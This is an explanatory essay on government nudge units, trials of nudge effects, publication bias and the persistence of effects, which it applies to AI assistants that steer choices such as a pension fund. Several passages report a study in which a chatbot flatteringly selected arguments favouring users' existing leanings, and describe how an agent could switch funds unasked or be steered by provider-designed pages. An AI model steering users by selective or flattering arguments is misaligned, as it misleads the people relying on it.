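# What government nudge units reveal about AI systems steering user choices

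## Nudges, nudge units and what it means for an assistant to steer

A nudge is a change in how a choice is presented that predictably shifts what people do, while leaving every option open and the incentives largely unchanged. Since 2010, several governments have set up teams, usually called nudge units, that design such changes and test them in experiments. Conversational AI systems now do some of the same work when people ask them for recommendations. A nudge unit that rewrites a tax letter and an assistant that lists three pension funds both determine what a person sees before deciding. By 2026, ChatGPT alone had a billion weekly users, according to *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), an experimental study of people who consult a chatbot before making a decision. Nudge units have been running trials for more than fifteen years, so their record is an obvious place to look for evidence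 of what this kind of influence does.

### Choice architecture, nudges and defaults

Richard Thaler, an economist, and Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar, supplied most of the vocabulary in *The Cafeteria* (2008), the opening of their book *Nudge*. It tells of a food director in a school system who finds that pupils eat differently depending on what stands at eye level and whether the desserts come first or last. The layout of the counter is an example of choice architecture: the way options are selected, ordered, described and preset when someone has to choose. Whoever arranges it is a choice architect, and no arrangement is neutral, because the food has to stand somewhere. (The director is an invented character, so the 25% swings in consumption that the story gives her are an illustration and not a measurement.)

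Under Thaler and Sunstein's definition, a nudge forbids no options, leaves economic incentives roughly unchanged, and can be avoided with little effort or expense. Putting fruit at eye level in a school cafeteria is a nudge because pupils who want chips can still reach for them, while banning junk food is not because it removes that option.

A default is the option a person gets by doing nothing. A new phone, for example, comes with a ringtone already set, and many owners never change it. *Choice Architecture* (Thaler, Sunstein and Balz, 2012) lists defaults first among a choice architect's tools. In one of Thaler and Sunstein's examples, an employee named Janet paid $1,000 into her retirement plan last year and forgets to fill in this year's form. Her employer must either repeat last year's contribution or reset it to zero. They would choose the default that employees in Janet's position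 would want on reflection, which varies with the product. Repeating last year's choice suits health insurance, because few people mean to cancel it. A reset suits an account for childcare costs, because needs change from year to year and employees lose whatever they don't spend.

Thaler and Sunstein call their general programme libertarian paternalism because it tries to make people better off, by their own judgment, while leaving them free to refuse. Critics have objected to both words.

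### How the units measure an effect

Nudge units test many of their ideas in randomised controlled trials, experiments that assign people by chance to a treatment or a comparison group. One trial listed in the publications of the Office of Evaluation Sciences, a US government team, tested letters meant to encourage people to enrol in health insurance. It covered 744,510 people on HealthCare.gov, the federal insurance marketplace, in the last two weeks of the 2015 enrolment period. With that many people assigned by chance, the groups should be alike in age, health and income, so a later difference in enrolment would suggest that the letters had an effect.

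For yes-or-no outcomes such as enrolment, researchers usually report the effect in percentage points, the difference between two percentages. If 10% of savers pick a fund when it is listed third and 12% pick it when it is listed first, the rise is 2 percentage points. It is also a 20% increase, which sounds much more impressive. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* reports its result both ways. Its chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument that supported the user's initial leaning than one that opposed it, and it gave 63% more supporting arguments than opposing ones. Both figures describe the same tilt and would fit a chatbot that raised about 75% of the supporting arguments and 46% of the opposing ones.

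Outcomes on a scale, such as pounds saved or electricity used, call for another unit. The standardised effect size, written d, divides the difference between the group averages by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely people vary:

d = (average in the treatment group − average in the comparison group) ÷ standard deviation

Suppose employees who receive a reminder save £210 a month on average, employees who receive none save £200, and the standard deviation is £50. Then d is the £10 difference divided by £50, or 0.2. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. Reviewers can use d to compare a savings trial with an electricity trial, but it can mislead them about the amount of money saved, because the same £10 difference would give a d of only 0.1 if the standard deviation were £100.

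### From Cabinet Office team to consultancy

A few months before he became the UK's prime minister in 2010, David Cameron asked in a TED talk how to make things better without spending more money. Harford (2026) recalls in *Nudge or tax?* that one of his answers was to use more behavioural science. The Behavioural Insights Team (BIT) was set up that year. It began with seven people in the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of the UK government, according to Nesta, the innovation foundation that now owns the team. David Halpern led BIT from the start until 2024, when Sanders (2024) reported his departure in *The end of an area for evidence-based government*. Much of the team's early work concerned letters, forms and routine conversations. For instance, it reworded tax reminders and tried out job-centre interviews about a claimant's goals and next steps instead of compliance.

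The team left government in 2014. A new company took it over, with ownership split between the state, the employees and Nesta, which had been a government agency until 2011. *Nesta Buys 'Nudge Unit' Behavioural Insights* (2021), in the trade paper Daily Research News Online, describes the split as equal thirds, while Nesta gives its own share as 30%. The Independent's *Whitehall sells pioneering 'Nudge Unit' for £2m* put Nesta's contribution at £1.9 million in financing and services. The government promised to keep buying the team's work, and the company could sell to other countries and to private firms. In December 2021 Nesta took full ownership in a £15.4 million deal. By then BIT had around 250 staff and a turnover above £20 million. It had run more than 700 randomised trials and worked with governments in over 50 countries.

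Within about a decade, a group of officials who advised ministers had become a consultancy with customers. Early on, the magazine Private Eye accused BIT of charging departments "eye-watering rates", according to Daily Research News Online. Nesta describes BIT as a commercial company with a social purpose, and says its profits go into social projects. Nesta's *Four big shifts* also mentions a BIT project with Meta on how companies create digital environments, and BIT's *AI & Human Behaviour* (2025) proposes to apply behavioural science to how people and AI systems interact. A government team and a consultancy may well write the same letter, but they can still differ over which letters are worth writing, because a consultancy needs someone to pay for the work.

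The American counterpart has stayed inside government. On 15 September 2015 President Obama signed an executive order on federal agencies' use of behavioural insights, and APS's *The US Office of Evaluation Sciences Releases 2016-2017 Results* traces both a White House behavioural science team and the Office of Evaluation Sciences (OES) to that order. OES sits in the General Services Administration (GSA), which provides buildings, purchasing and technology for the rest of the government. An early profile, FedScoop's *GSA office tasked with data-based solutions is growing up*, named federal datasets and behavioural science as the two core elements of OES's work. The description on its current home page mentions evaluation and evidence but no longer includes behavioural science.

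OES was still operating in June 2026, when it was recruiting fellows for terms of at least a year. The Office of Evaluation Sciences' *Apply for an OES Evaluation Fellowship!* (2026) lists an evaluation of generative AI chat tools among the office's projects. But conditions around the office have worsened. GSA's *Capacity Assessment for Evaluation and Evidence Building* (2025), which gives the office's formal name as the Evaluation Sciences Division, found strong support for evidence among the agency's leaders but too few staff to produce much of it after a reorganisation and job cuts. Hart (2026), in *The Federal Evidence Workforce Since the Evidence Act Became Law*, counts a 16.6% fall in evidence-related federal jobs between January 2025 and August 2026, compared with 12.1% across the whole government. Those figures do not separate out programme evaluators, so they show conditions around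 OES, not its size. OES commits to sharing every finding, including null ones, which matters for anyone who wants to use its results.

### Six ways to steer a pension choice

Suppose that Ruth has started a new job. Her employer's pension scheme offers twelve funds and puts her contributions into a default fund unless she picks another. She asks an AI assistant to help her choose. Steering, in the sense used from here on, is any influence on which fund she ends up with, and the assistant can exert it in six ways:

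- It names some funds, perhaps three, and leaves out the other nine.
- It puts the three in an order.
- It describes them, for example by giving a charge as 0.5% a year or as £5 a year on every £1,000.
- It asks her questions first, such as how she would feel about losing money.
- It gives arguments for or against a fund.
- It acts as an agent, a system that carries out the choice, and makes the switch on the scheme's website itself.

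Whether these are nudges depends partly on how strictly one reads the definition. Thaler and Sunstein define a nudge mainly by what it must not do, and taken literally their definition covers a great deal, including plain advice. In *The Definition of Nudge and Libertarian Paternalism*, Hansen (2016) prefers a test taken from another remark in their book, that a nudge changes people's behaviour even though a perfectly rational chooser would ignore it. On Hansen's reading, a nudge works through biases, habits and mental limits, and its effect does not depend on new relevant options, changed incentives, new facts or sound arguments.

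Ordering meets both versions. Ruth sees the same three funds with the same charges, she can pick the last as easily as the first, and a perfectly rational saver would not care which came first. But if the assistant says it has ranked the funds from best to worst, the order becomes a claim about quality, and position is hard to separate from advice. A sensible person who trusts the assistant then has reason to act on the order.

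The wording of a description can also be a nudge. A charge of 0.5% is the same as a charge of £5 per £1,000, so if one wording puts Ruth off more than the other, the wording has nudged her. Sunstein holds that providing information, such as telling Ruth about a fund's exit fee that she did not know about, is certainly a nudge too. Hansen disagrees, because a fully rational saver would also want to know about the fee. Hansen's view is more convincing, because if every fact counted as a nudge, there would be little new about nudging. Even Hansen counts reminders as nudges, since they work by making a known fact stand out at the right moment.

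It is harder to say whether choosing which funds to name is a nudge. Ruth can still read about the other nine on the scheme's website, so a shortlist can count as a nudge under Thaler and Sunstein's definition if looking further is easy. But if the assistant leaves out the fund that would have suited her best, even a perfectly rational person who had only the shortlist would choose differently. Hansen's definition excludes adding relevant options for that kind of reason, and the same logic applies to leaving them out. His definition does allow adding options that ought to make no difference. His example is a pair of laptops, one at $400 with 300 GB of storage and one at $300 with 200 GB. When a shop adds a third at $450 with 250 GB, which is worse than the first on both price and storage, more people buy the first. An assistant could do this to Ruth by including a fund that charges more and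 has performed worse than the one it is steering her towards.

Questions are an easily overlooked form of influence. Martino Banchio, an economist at Bocconi University, gives the example of someone who asks an assistant for a restaurant and is asked about meat or fish, elegant or informal, and budget. By the end, the questions have determined much of the choice. Older evidence shows that the order of questions alone can change what people report. Thaler and Sunstein describe an experiment in which students were asked how happy they were and how often they went on dates. The two answers barely correlated (0.11) when the happiness question came first, but correlated strongly (0.62) when the dating question did. If the assistant asks Ruth how she would feel about a 20% loss before asking how many years she has until retirement, her answers may be more cautious than they would be in the reverse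 order. That effect is a nudge. But her answers also give the assistant facts that any good adviser would need, and a shortlist based on those facts is ordinary advice.

Persuasion fits the definition of a nudge least well, because it works through what is said for or against an option and leaves the options and their placement unchanged. Hansen doesn't count sound arguments as nudges but does count fallacies, since a fallacy succeeds only with people who reason imperfectly. That distinction works for a single argument, but less well for the pattern in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, where the chatbot tended to choose arguments for what the user already favoured. Every argument Ruth hears for a low-risk fund could be true and relevant while the assistant leaves out the best ones against it. Selecting sound arguments in this way is still choice architecture, much like arranging dishes on a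 counter. It doesn't necessarily push people further apart. In the same experiment, the chatbot made participants' choices converge on average, and according to the study, a flattering reply can still raise considerations the user had neglected.

Banchio writes that assistants cannot choose for us and that the final decision stays with the user. That is true of an assistant that only talks. Once Ruth lets an agent log in and move her money, she makes no decision at that moment for a nudge to alter, and a switch she learns about a month later was not "easy to avoid". The default fund also requires no action from her, but the scheme set it in advance for all its members and she could look it up, whereas the agent picks for her alone. How much the agent decides depends on her instructions. If she said only "sort out my pension", the agent decides. If she told it to find the cheapest fund that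 tracks world share prices, she made most of the choice herself. If it fills in the form and waits for her approval, the arrangement is close to a default.

Websites can also nudge the agent. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) examines how digital nudges shape the choices of agents that operate websites through their buttons and menus. A pension provider could then design a page to steer the agent towards the provider's own fund, and Ruth would never see the page.

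## How large nudge effects are when unpublished trials are counted

Few people would worry if the order in which an assistant lists three pension funds changed the choice of one saver in a thousand, but regulators probably would if it changed the choice of one in five. Nudge trials give some idea of where in that range such effects usually fall, though the estimate depends on which trials one counts. The average nudge has a large effect in academic journals, and about a sixth of that effect in the complete records of two American nudge units.

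### The complete records of two nudge units

For *RCTs to Scale*, DellaVigna and Linos (2022) obtained the results of all 165 trials that two units, OES and BIT's North American office, ran in the United States between 2015 and July 2019. BIT's office mostly worked with city governments. The trials included almost 37 million people. About 87% of the trials had never appeared in a working paper or a journal.

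To make the results comparable, DellaVigna and Linos kept only randomised trials with a clear comparison group, a yes-or-no outcome and no financial incentives. They also left out the one trial that changed a default, because it was so unlike the others. The remaining 126 trials tested 241 nudges and covered more than 23 million people. Most of the nudges were letters, emails and postcards. In one OES trial, for instance, some members of the armed forces received the usual email about re-enrolling in a savings plan, while others received a shorter, personalised one that set out the steps and stressed what they stood to lose.

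For the academic sample, DellaVigna and Linos applied the same rules to the trials in two published reviews. This gave them 26 trials of 74 nudges, with about 505,000 participants.

In trials published in journals, nudges increased the share of people who took the encouraged action by an average of 8.7 percentage points, from 26.0% in the comparison groups. In the nudge units' trials, the average increase was 1.4 points, from 17.3%. These are relative increases of 33% and 8%. A few large effects pull both averages up. The median increase was 4.1 points in the journals and 0.5 in the units, so half of the units' nudges increased the share by half a point or less.

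The units' figure is more trustworthy because both units logged every trial and its result, so their average includes the failures. A researcher whose trial finds no effect may never write it up, and a journal may reject the paper if she does. Striking or favourable results are therefore more likely to reach readers, and the distortion this causes is called publication bias.

DellaVigna and Linos also asked 66 academics and 28 nudge practitioners to predict the results. The median practitioner expected an effect of 1.95 points in the units' trials, close to the actual result, while the median academic expected 4.0. The practitioners were more likely to have run several field experiments, and had presumably seen more of them fail.

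### Why small trials exaggerate

Publication bias distorts results most when trials are small. Suppose 17.5% of people pay a bill on time without a reminder, and a reminder truly raises this by 1.4 percentage points. A researcher sends the reminder to only one of two equal-sized groups.

Her estimate will not be exactly 1.4, because chance puts more prompt payers in one group than in the other. The standard error measures how far such an estimate typically strays from the truth. For two groups of n people and a payment rate of p, it is roughly:

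standard error = √(2 × p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if a difference at least that large would occur less than 5% of the time when the nudge had no effect. In practice, the estimate has to be more than 1.96 standard errors from zero.

Suppose a reminder's true effect is 1.4 percentage points, and a researcher tests it with 400 people in each group. The standard error is about 2.7 points, so only estimates above about 5.3 points are statistically significant. An estimate that exactly matched the true effect would be insignificant. About 8% of such trials would pass the threshold by chance, and they would report an average effect of about 6.5 points. If journals published only those trials, readers would think the reminder worked more than four times as well as it does.

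With 50,000 people in each group, the standard error falls to 0.24 points and the threshold for significance to about 0.5 points. Almost every trial would reach significance, with estimates close to 1.4 points. Even if journals rejected every insignificant result, the published estimates would still be roughly accurate.

A trial's statistical power is its chance of reaching significance when the effect is real. It is about 8% in the small trial and nearly 100% in the large one. Researchers commonly aim for 80%, which in this example would take about 12,000 people per group. The median group that received a nudge had 10,006 people in the units' trials and 484 in the trials published in journals. To be detected with 80% power, the median academic nudge needed a true effect of 6.3 points, while the median nudge in the units needed 0.8.

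Low power distorts an average only when the low estimates go unpublished. If every trial is counted, the estimates that are too low cancel out those that are too high. DellaVigna and Linos simulated this with the units' results. When they shrank the trials to academic size but counted all of them, the average effect stayed at 1.4 percentage points. When they also applied journals' selective publication, it rose to 3.4. With the same selection but the units' large samples, it was 2.4.

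### What accounts for the gap

DellaVigna and Linos found signs that the published papers had been selected for statistically significant results. They took the most significant nudge in each paper and divided its effect by its standard error. A ratio of 1.96 is the usual threshold for significance. Nine papers had ratios between 1.96 and 2.96, and only two had ratios between 0.96 and 1.96. The nudge units' trials show no such drop below the threshold.

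From this pattern, DellaVigna and Linos estimated that a trial with no significant result was a tenth as likely to be published as a trial with at least one. Correcting for that lowers the journals' average from 8.7 points to 3.9, which removes about two thirds of the 7.3-point gap between journals and units. In a fuller model that also allows for the types of nudge, selective publication accounts for 77% of the gap, and they put the share at about 70% overall. These estimates are imprecise because there were only 26 academic trials. The corrected average of 3.9 points has a standard error of 1.9, so the true academic average could be close to that of the units.

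Most of the remaining gap comes from differences between the nudges. In the journals, 28% of nudges involved meeting people in person, and those had an average effect of 14.8 points. The units hardly ever did this. Involving academics made no visible difference, since the OES trials that included university faculty had an average effect of 1.0 point.

The figure of 1.4 points is therefore mainly an average for official letters and emails. DellaVigna and Linos regard it as a likely lower bound on what behavioural science can do, partly because the units could rarely change defaults and partly because an agency can adopt the best version from a trial instead of the average one. Fifteen of the units' nudges redesigned the choice itself, for example by asking people to choose actively, and these averaged 7.0 points. But seven nudges on websites had no effect on average, and one redesigned site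 meant to attract applicants to a city board had a negative effect. An AI assistant that shortlists and orders pension funds is closer to redesigning a choice than to rewording a letter. So 1.4 points would be a poor estimate of its effect, but fifteen nudges are too few to give a good one, and direct trials of AI assistants are better evidence.

### Mistakes among the largest effects

Some of the largest published effects have a simpler explanation than luck. Uri, Joe and Leif, three behavioural scientists who write the research-methods blog Data Colada, sorted the 74 academic effects by size for *Meaningless Means #2* (2022) and read the original papers, starting with the largest effect.

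The three largest effects all came from one experiment in a Swedish supermarket, where a member of the research team, dressed as an employee, stopped shoppers to talk about organic bananas. When he mentioned that they cost no more than other brands, the organic share of banana sales rose from 25% to 76%. But the researchers used the previous week's sales as the comparison instead of assigning shoppers at random, so a difference in price or ripeness between the two weeks could have produced some of the change. Removing this paper lowers the average effect in the academic studies from 8.7 percentage points to 6.4.

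The fourth-largest effect came from a researcher whom Cornell University had found guilty of misconduct, including data falsification. The seventh-largest, 27 points, came from a trial in school cafeterias. It combined the effect of nudges with that of a professional chef who had changed the food, and it included a gap of almost 22 points that existed between the schools before the trial began. Subtracting that gap leaves about 5 points for the nudges and the chef together.

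DellaVigna and Linos responded by rechecking the largest 37 of the 74 effects, and found only one more study that might need to be excluded. Their revised average was also 6.4 points, still more than four times the nudge units' average. Their main conclusion therefore holds, but it is uncomfortable that a single paper about bananas accounted for a quarter of the original average.

### The dispute over the average

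In a 2022 review in the journal PNAS, Mertens and colleagues pooled 447 effects from 212 publications and found an average effect of d = 0.43, which is small to medium. That July, the journal published several replies that all used the same data to argue that the figure was much too high.

Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, fitted many models of publication bias and gave most weight to those that predicted the data best. Their corrected average effect was d = 0.04, or 0.11 when they used only the most precise estimate from each study. Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, tried three other corrections and got −0.01, 0.07 and 0.08. Bakdash and Marusich (2022), in *Left-truncated effects and overestimated meta-analytic means*, found that results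 at the negative end of the range were missing, probably because of substantial publication bias.

An average effect near zero doesn't mean that nudges do nothing, because effects can differ from one nudge to another. If five nudges each raise saving by 3 points and five others each lower it by 3 points, the average is zero even though all ten have an effect. If nine nudges do nothing and the tenth adds 10 points, the average is only 1 point, but the tenth is well worth using. The real variation in effects between studies that remains after allowing for chance is called heterogeneity.

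The critics also found that nudge effects vary widely. Szaszi and colleagues point out that, even if publication bias is severe, 95% of the effects in the Mertens data would fall within about 1.0 of the average of 0.08, a range from strongly harmful to strongly beneficial. They conclude that nudges may work under certain conditions, but that researchers have barely identified those conditions, with defaults one of the few exceptions.

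Maier and colleagues' title also overstates their results. They report Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit an average effect of exactly zero with how well they fit some other average. For all nudges together the factor was 0.95, so the data favoured neither. For nudges that provide information it was 34 to 1 in favour of zero. For nudges that change the structure of the choice, a category that includes defaults, it was again close to even. They accept that some nudges might be effective, since they found that effects varied everywhere except in finance.

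In September 2026, Ulrich Schimmack, a psychologist who studies how well published findings replicate, examined how much nudge effects vary in *What is the Effect of Nudging?*, published in Replication Index. He re-ran two of the corrections and found that they imply standard deviations of 0.3 and 0.5 in the true effects, around averages close to zero. Both corrections assume that true effects follow a bell curve. A bell curve centered near zero contains about as many negative effects as positive ones, yet 91% of the estimates in the Mertens data are positive. The corrections therefore imply that a great many negative results went unpublished.

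Schimmack argues that the published results would fit just as well with a lopsided distribution, in which most nudges have a slight positive effect, a few have a large one, and hardly any have a negative one. We cannot tell from the published results alone which account is right.

The nudge units' records help settle this, at least for the kind of nudge the units test. A quarter of their estimates were at or below 0.06 points, half were between 0.06 and 1.4, and a few were much larger. In DellaVigna and Linos's model, 78% of trials came from a group with an average effect of 0.35 points, and the rest from a group with an average of 5.1. This is the lopsided pattern that Schimmack describes. DellaVigna and Linos also warn that assuming a bell curve would give biased estimates, which is a reason to doubt the lowest corrected figures.

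Their evidence agrees less well with his other claim, that the Mertens data show little sign of selection for significance. Of the positive results, 66% are significant, and he estimates that 46% would be if researchers had published everything. But the uncertainty around that estimate runs from 17% to 73%, so, as he acknowledges, there could have been a lot of selection or none.

Schimmack also uses a statistical model to estimate an expected replication rate of 72%, with a range from 60% to 79%. This is the share of significant positive studies that would give a significant positive result again if researchers repeated them exactly. Schimmack expects the actual rate to be lower, because replications are rarely exact and effects differ between places and populations. A study can also replicate in this sense even if the second effect is half the size of the first. Still, a literature made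 up mostly of flukes would probably have a much lower expected replication rate.

An official choosing among untested letters can't know which will succeed, so she needs an average that includes the failures. But an average over hundreds of other nudges is almost no help in deciding whether to keep a letter that has already worked in two large trials.

The Data Colada bloggers go further and reject even the corrected averages. *Meaningless Means #1* (Joe, Leif and Uri, 2022) looks at the largest and smallest food effects in the Mertens review. The largest, d = 3.08, came from a study in which a university cafeteria served some customers 50% more pasta and they ate more. The smallest, −0.24, came from a survey in which people picked fewer vegetarian dishes when an imaginary menu listed them in a separate section. The average of the two, 1.42, describes neither effect. The researcher who ran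 the pasta study said it hadn't involved a nudge.

The pasta effect is large partly because of how it was measured, since d increases when people's results vary less. Schimmack notes that everyone who cleared the plate received the same score, which made the standard deviation unusually small. Measured by the calories in the whole meal, the effect was about 0.8.

Joe and colleagues also doubt the corrections. Maier and colleagues' finance result would mean that giving drivers a default type of car insurance and reminding borrowers of a promise to repay have the same effect, which is zero. That is hard to believe, and is a reason not to assume that Ruth's choice of pension fund is immune to steering.

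### Reviews of a wider range of interventions

Later reviews have mostly found a small positive average effect or none, though individual effects vary. *A Meta-Meta-Analysis of Behavior Change Interventions* (Kaiser, Kloidt and colleagues, 2025) combined 269 earlier reviews covering 6,327 randomised trials and over 9 million people. The average effect was d = 0.17 before correction for publication bias and 0.06 after it. The corrected effects had a standard deviation of about 0.13, roughly twice the average. The data include financial incentives and training in decision skills as well as nudges, so 0.06 is not an estimate for nudges alone.

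In *No evidence that nonincentivized behavioral interventions effectively mitigate climate change*, Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues (2026) re-examined 144 estimates from 91 studies that tried to change behaviors such as energy use, recycling and travel without paying people. The average improvement was d = 0.09 before correction and 0.00 after it, and the data fitted a zero average 63.5 times better than a non-zero one.

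That result depends heavily on one assumption. Small studies in this field report larger effects than big ones do, and the correction treats this difference as bias. When Hardaker and colleagues used only models of selective publication, the average improvement was 0.06 and the data no longer favoured either answer. Small studies might have larger real effects, for example because researchers can visit every household in a study of fifty but can only send letters in a study of fifty thousand. Hardaker and colleagues acknowledge that influences other than publication bias may be involved.

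A more worrying problem for the field is that even many of the larger studies were too small to detect small effects reliably. Studies with more than 500 people per group had an uncorrected average effect of only 0.028. Detecting an effect of that size with 80% power takes at least 40,100 participants, and only eight of the 17 estimates from these studies had that many.

Nobody has fully explained why some nudges work so much better than others. In *Scaling Nudges*, Saccardo, Dai and colleagues (2025) analysed 123 nudge trials with more than 20 million participants and identified two factors that contribute to the difference, people's prior motivation and substitution between behaviours.

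### When a small effect matters

A rise of 1.4 percentage points means that 14,000 more people act for every million who receive a letter. If the agency was already going to write to them, better wording costs almost nothing, and even half a point may be worth having. The same arithmetic applies to steering that doesn't benefit the user. If steering moved 1% of a million savers to one pension provider, the provider would gain 10,000 customers, and hardly any savers would notice.

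List, Rodemeier and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Behavioral Policies*, argue that an effect is only large or small in comparison with what another policy could achieve. They gathered 1,289 estimates from 610 studies of nudges and prices in five markets, and worked out what change in price would have the same effect as the average nudge:

equivalent price change = average effect of the nudge ÷ price elasticity

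The average electricity nudge, typically a report comparing a household's use with its neighbours', cuts use by 4.75%. Household electricity has a price elasticity of about 0.45, meaning that a 10% price rise cuts use by about 4.5%. A tax would therefore have to raise the price by nearly 11% to match the average nudge, and few governments would propose that.

List and colleagues then estimated the total gain to society from the nudge and from the best possible tax or subsidy, each compared with no policy.

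| Market | Average nudge effect | Equivalent price change | Yearly gain from nudge | Yearly gain from tax or subsidy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 4.75% less use | 11% tax | $104 per household | $744 per household |
| Cigarettes | about 14% less demand | 28% tax | $104 per smoker | $69 per smoker |
| Flu vaccines | 35% more vaccinations | 104% subsidy | $28 per person | $61 per person |
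| Water | 6.5% less use | 17% tax | $23 per household | $26 per household |
| Alcohol | 19% less consumption | 34% tax | $196 per drinker | $278 per drinker |

Nudges changed behaviour more per dollar in all five markets. For flu vaccines, for example, a dollar spent on nudges achieved about four times as much as a dollar spent on subsidies. Yet taxes and subsidies produced larger total gains in every market except cigarettes. A government can keep raising a tax until it has the effect it wants, but it can do little to increase a nudge's modest effect. The low cost of nudges is therefore a good reason to use them alongside other policies, but not in place of them.

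The exception for cigarettes depends on the main estimates' assumption that a nudge completely corrects the mistake it targets, such as forgetting an appointment or underrating a health risk. If it corrects only part of the mistake, taxes do better for cigarettes too. American cigarette taxes are also already close to the level that List and colleagues calculate to be best, so a further nudge would do more harm than good by their measure.

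The price equivalents are probably too high. List and colleagues relied on published studies, and their tests showed signs of publication bias for electricity, cigarettes and flu vaccines. They report that correcting for this bias barely changes most results. But for that correction they assume that significant nudge results are only about 1.6 times as likely to be published as others, while DellaVigna and Linos put the ratio at ten.

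The flu figure shows how much this could matter. At the 39% vaccination rate that List and colleagues use, a 35% increase is almost 14 percentage points. The 30 health nudges in the units' records averaged 0.7 percentage points. The comparison is loose because those nudges covered more than vaccination, but the type of nudge probably doesn't explain the whole difference. List and colleagues also count health education as a nudge, along with short alcohol counselling programmes that cost about $57 per person. Their ranking of policies is more reliable than the exact taxes, because it held in four of the five markets regardless of how fully they assumed nudges correct mistakes.

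### Reading a steering trial

Several rules follow for anyone reading a trial of steering, whether a government letter or an AI assistant does the steering.

- Ask how many trials the organisation ran, and not just how many it published. If a company tests twenty wordings that make no difference, there is a 64% chance that at least one will look statistically significant. Outsiders can only check the number if they can see a full record, which is the argument for a public register of company trials.
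- Work out the smallest effect that could have reached significance, which is about twice the standard error. If that is 5 points, a reported effect of 6 is probably exaggerated, and a finding of "no effect" doesn't rule out a useful 2.
- Check that chance alone decided who was in the comparison group, and that only the steering differed between the groups. The banana study fails the first test and the combined cafeteria figure fails the second.
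- Look for the starting rate, and convert percentages into points, since the units' 8% increase was a rise of only 1.4 points.
- Note what the researchers measured and when. Booking a vaccination is easier to influence than getting one, and a result from the first week leaves open whether the effect lasts or merely displaces something else.
- Be wary of results for part of the sample. The largest effect of a reminder in the Mertens review, d = 1.18, came from 20 white teenagers in a sleep study of 46 that had found no effect overall.
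- Ask for the spread of effects as well as the average, and then look for the trials closest to the case in hand. A single large trial of the order in which an assistant lists funds would say more about Ruth's pension than the average of 447 assorted nudges.
- Compare the effect with what else could produce it. If an assistant's reminder persuades as many people to save as a 1% employer contribution would, that is impressive for a reminder, but a 5% contribution might still do them more good.

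## Whether nudge effects last and whether they are net gains

Suppose a reminder raises the share of employees who pay into a pension by 2 percentage points this month. Over a career, that could mean a good deal of extra saving or none at all. The reminders may stop working after the first few, or employees may go back to their old habits once the reminders end. Employees may also keep paying into the pension but save less elsewhere, and end up no richer.

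In *How Long Do Treatment Effects Last?*, Allcott and Rogers use "durability" for an effect that holds up while the treatment continues and "persistence" for one that remains after it stops. "Substitution" means a change that replaces something people would have done anyway in another place or at another time.

To measure durability, researchers keep nudging one group and never nudge another. Measuring persistence requires a third group whose nudges stop partway through the trial. To detect substitution, researchers have to track what people do in areas the nudge didn't target. Some of the best evidence on lasting effects comes from electricity meters.

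### Home energy reports

Many American utilities mail households home energy reports, produced by a company named Opower. Each report compares the household's electricity use with that of about 100 similar homes nearby and suggests ways to use less. Allcott and Rogers (2014), in *The Short-Run and Long-Run Effects of Behavioral Interventions*, followed the three longest-running programmes, which covered 234,000 households, for four to five years. Households were chosen at random to get the reports, and some of those were chosen at random to stop getting them after about two years.

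At one site the meters recorded use every day. Households cut their use within days of each early report, but it then rose again, fast enough that the effect might have disappeared within a few months without another report. These swings shrank with repetition, and after the first four reports the immediate drop was about a fifth of its original size.

When the reports stopped after two years, the effect shrank by only 10–20% a year. But in the third to fifth years, the effect was 50–60% larger in households that kept getting reports than in those whose reports had stopped. Regulators' analysts had usually assumed that the savings would end when the reports did, which implied savings of $41 to $63 per household over the period. The actual savings were $100 to $149.

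A household might keep saving electricity because its members have learned to switch off the lights or because they have bought efficient bulbs. Brandon, Ferraro and colleagues (2026), in *Do The Effects of Nudges Persist?*, separated these explanations by looking at people who moved house. When a resident left, Opower stopped sending reports to that address. The resident took their habits with them, but the bulbs and draught-proofing mostly stayed in the home.

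Across 38 trials, Brandon and colleagues found almost 140,000 homes whose first resident had moved out after the fourth report or later. The reports had cut electricity use in these homes by 2.1% before the move, and use was still 1.1% lower after someone else moved in. About 52% of the effect therefore remained after the move, though the true share could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 26% to 78%.

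This reasoning assumes that the reports didn't influence who moved in. Brandon and colleagues can't rule out such an influence, but two of their findings fit their explanation. They detected no effect after the tenant left in rented homes, where tenants can change little. More of the effect remained in homes with electric heating, where draught-proofing saves electricity.

Equipment would also explain why other nudges fade. Brandon and colleagues collected earlier trials of nudges that, like the energy reports, told people how they compared with others. One year after the nudges stopped, an average of 65% of the effect remained for energy and water use, but only 4% for charitable giving, saving, voting and compliance with rules. They projected some of these figures from shorter follow-ups. Voters have to turn out again at every election, with no equivalent of a bulb that a household buys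 once. Counting the cost of the equipment lowers the estimated net benefits of the energy reports by 14–56%.

### What remains after other nudges stop

*Meta-analysis of randomised controlled trials testing behavioural interventions to promote household action* (Nisa, Bélanger and colleagues, 2019) reviewed trials on energy, travel, water, food and recycling. It found a very small average improvement during the interventions (d = 0.09) and no evidence that the improvement lasted after they ended.

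The evidence for the second finding is weak because only 15 of the 83 studies checked what happened after the intervention ended. Their average effect was d = 0.13 in the desired direction, slightly more than the effect during the interventions, but the uncertainty ranged from an improvement of 0.42 to a deterioration of 0.28. The data are too imprecise to show whether the effects lasted. Half of all the interventions in the review took a week or less, so they were more like a single energy report than two years of reports.

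*How Effective is Nudging in the Long Run?* (Mehic, 2026) combined 140 effects from 42 publications to examine the long-term effects of environmental nudges. The average was d = 0.30. Effects declined gradually but were still clearly positive up to about 60 days after the nudge, and varied increasingly after that. This decline is more credible than the average, which is probably too high given how much Hardaker and colleagues' estimate for climate-related behaviour shrank once they corrected for publication bias. Researchers also have more reason to follow up a nudge that worked at first than one that failed.

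Repeating an intervention doesn't always help. *Long-Run Effects of Behavioral Interventions* reports a 14-month experiment in which repeated newsletters with information and encouragement did not reduce the average amount of meat people said they ate, though those who already ate little meat cut down moderately.

### Why defaults last and their effects still shrink

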